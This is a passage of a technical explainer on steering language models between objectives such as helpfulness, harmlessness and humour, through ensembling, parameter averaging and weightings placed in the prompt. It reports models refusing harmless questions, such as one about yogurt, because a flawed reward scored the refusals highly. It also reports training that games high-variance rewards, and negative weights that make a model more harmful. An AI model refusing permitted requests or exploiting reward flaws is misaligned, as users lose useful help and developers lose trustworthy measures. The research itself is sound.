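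Combining the models token by token only approximates the product of their probabilities for whole responses. Suppose two models both start a response with "Yes" or "Well", each with probability 0.5. After "Well", both always continue in the same way. After "Yes", one model chooses between two continuations with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other with 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the token-by-token product gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5. In the product of whole responses, before normalization, each of the two responses that start with "Yes" gets 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.15, and the one that starts with "Well" gets 0.5. After normalization, the correct probability of "Yes" is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The token-by-token product differs because it doesn't account for later disagreement between the models. Correcting it would require an estimate of what can follow each partial text, much like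 the value of a state in Q-learning.

Multiplying probabilities token by token can be a poor approximation to multiplying the probabilities of whole responses. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the small model GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities both ways. Compared with the whole-response product, the token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". They also compared both products with the probabilities from a single prompt asking for a favourite physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-response product and 0.090 for the token-by-token product. Models trained from the same reference model and kept close to it should differ less than GPT-2's outputs did under these two prompts.

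Chan and colleagues correct this by extending many partial responses in parallel, repeatedly copying those that the token rule weights too low and dropping those it weights too high. The result approaches the whole-response product as the number of partial responses grows, but this takes more computation.

Even the basic method has to run every model trained on a single reward for each token. When Shi and colleagues gave three objectives equal weight, the method achieved 12.8 per cent more overall reward than averaging the models' parameters. It did less well than separate training at balancing harmlessness and humour. The formula also accepts negative weights, which is a safety concern. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, although nobody had trained a model to be harmful.

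### Averaging parameters

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed combining the single-reward models more efficiently, by averaging their parameters using the user's weights. The result is one ordinary model, so generating text takes no more computation than usual.

On summaries written by LLaMA-7B, averaging did about as well as separate training for each weighting, and it took only two training runs. The score was the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower was better. For news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340. For Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186.

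Shi and colleagues proved that averaging parameters has no general guarantee. One reason is that different parameters can produce identical behaviour. An attention layer, for example, multiplies two matrices, and reversing the sign of both leaves the output unchanged. Averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero, which breaks the layer. Rame and colleagues start all the models from the same pre-trained network to keep their parameters close. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the models still end up far apart, the average may do badly on every objective.

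The user's reward weights may also be the wrong weights for averaging the models' parameters. *Merge and Guide* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters. Suppose the two rewards' best parameters are one unit apart and the second reward falls four times as fast as the first. With equal weights, the best compromise lies 0.2 units from the second reward's best point and scores −0.4, but averaging the two models' parameters gives the midpoint, which scores −0.625. Bone Soups instead trains each model on a mixture of the rewards. If one model is trained with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with the reverse, their average scores −0.403. In practice, Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed for some mixtures, including the 0.6/0.4 mixture that the method's designers had recommended.

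Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how closely such shortcuts match training at the requested weight. They trained models at six evenly spaced weights on helpfulness, from 0 to 1. For the weights in between, one shortcut used the nearest trained model and the other averaged the two neighbouring models. The table gives each shortcut's mean difference from a model trained directly at the target weight, excluding the target of 0.5.

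| Shortcut | Difference in helpfulness score | Difference in harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest model | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Average of two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Averaging was closer overall, but it missed the helpfulness score by a wide margin when the target was 0.9. It differed detectably from direct training in five of the ten comparisons (two scores at each of five targets). Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between runs.

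### Putting the weighting in the prompt

A third approach trains one model that takes the weighting as part of its prompt, like a preference-conditioned policy in games and control. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, put a number for each objective before the user's text. They report that rewards rise consistently with the weights, including for weightings not used in training. Their method also penalises any gap between the average rewards and the weights, so the weights act partly as targets. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the method penalises rewards of 0.9 and 0.9, even though both are better than 0.5.

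In an October 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues give the model its weighting in plain instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful," and study which weightings it should see in training. When they drew weightings mostly near the centre of the range, the model learned a good front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but its front for humour and helpfulness collapsed. Drawing more weightings near the ends restored it. No fixed way of drawing weightings worked best for both pairs.

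Training on the average score can also neglect rare weightings. Suppose 10 per cent of the weightings are hard. A model that scores 6 on the easy ones and 1 on the hard ones averages 5.5, while one that scores 5 and 2 averages 4.7, so training favours the first. Lee and colleagues' algorithm, MAESTRO, therefore changes the distribution of weightings as it trains. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw eight weightings, generate a response for each, and score the responses by how they rank within the batch on each objective.
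2. Shift the distribution toward the weightings with the lowest weighted scores.
3. Draw 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution, and update the model with PPO on the weighted rewards.

A model can score low at some weights and still have no room to improve. If the only possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), even a perfect model scores 1 at either end of the range of weights and 0.5 in the middle. Alegre and colleagues' GPI-LS avoids relying on low scores by training on weights where it can identify a gain.

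Lee and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows harmlessness and helpfulness scores, averaged over five training runs, on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful prompts. Panacea builds the weighting into the network's parameters, and Rewards-in-Context puts target rewards in the prompt.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean weighted score | Score at worst weighting | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
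| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.12 |
| Separate training | – | – | – | 101.94 |

Separate training has no scores here because Lee and colleagues compare it with MAESTRO only by plotting the fronts. In those plots, MAESTRO matched or exceeded separate training. Training separately for eleven weightings took 101.94 hours, or about 9.3 hours each. One run of MAESTRO takes about as long as training for a single weighting, so it saves time for developers who need several.

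The trained model could also follow weights for a pair of objectives it had not been trained on. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's with the same prompts.

### Conflicting evidence on prompts

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026), published a month later, tested newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B, and found that prompts gave users little control. Its method, LambdaMix, gives each reward an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen model. LambdaMix mixes the adapters according to the weighting, generates responses with the mixture, and scores them with the same weighting. This trains the adapters together, whereas the models in a rewarded soup are trained separately.

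Across eleven weightings on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix moved the average helpfulness score by 1.93 and the average harmlessness score by 1.98. Prompting, with the same number of training responses, moved them by only 0.30 and 0.38. Prompting also moved a score in the wrong direction five times between neighbouring weightings, while LambdaMix did so once. When Karouzos and Aletras varied only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights during training, neither score moved by more than 0.18, so LambdaMix's wide range depends on varying both together.

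These results do not refute Lee and colleagues, because the prompted model in this comparison did not use MAESTRO's changing distribution. Neither paper tests the other's method. Lee and colleagues also found that the front from an earlier prompt-based method stayed collapsed on their model, although the method's designers had reported a wide front on a larger model. How well prompting works seems to depend heavily on the model and the training.

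LambdaMix had its clearest success on maths problems with instructions about format, length or wording. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the weight on accuracy increased the share of correct answers from 47 to 95 per cent, while compliance with the instructions fell from 98 to 75 per cent. Neither trend reversed at any point. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that switches between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

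The weights control average scores, so the score of a single response may not follow them. When asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, LambdaMix refused with all the weight on harmlessness and explained price anchoring with all the weight on helpfulness. The refusal scored 10.6 for harmlessness and the explanation scored 7.8, but the response at equal weights scored lower than both, at 5.8.

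### When the rewards mislead

A reward with a weight of 0.5 can have little effect if it varies much less than the other rewards. *MO-GRPO* (2025) studied a common training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. When the rewards were summed, the method tended to exploit those that varied a lot and ignore those that varied little. In translation, for example, it raised the readability score but neglected consistency with the original. Rescaling each reward to the same variance fixed this.

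But rescaling the rewards changes what the weights mean, because the trade-off they set between objectives then depends on how much each reward varies among the sampled responses. It also doesn't always help. In Karouzos and Aletras's tests, it raised LambdaMix's hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness on all four models, for maths on two of the four, and for rewriting comments on neither of the two models tested.

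Flawed rewards cause problems regardless of how the weights are applied. On another set of prompts, Lee and colleagues found that models with a high weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another, not used in training, penalised them. A user who asked for more harmlessness would have got a model that was less useful and no safer on such questions.

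Scores can also make two objectives appear to conflict when they may not. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, with helpfulness as one objective and honesty, truthfulness or instruction following as the other. At every weight, the score on the second objective fell below its starting value. But the responses had grown as long as 970 words and were full of repeated phrases. When the researchers limited repetition during generation, without retraining, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The responses may have improved, or the reward model may give repetitive text lower scores.

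For some objectives, the choice of weight makes little difference. On a human-labelled dataset, helpfulness and correctness improved together at every weight Tsoi and Dönmez tried. For summaries, Lee and colleagues paired a faithfulness reward with a second reward that ranked responses almost independently of it. MAESTRO gave nearly the same summaries at every weighting, and even separate training produced only a small range.

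When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, the same control lets a user reduce harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful output before release and restrict them where necessary.
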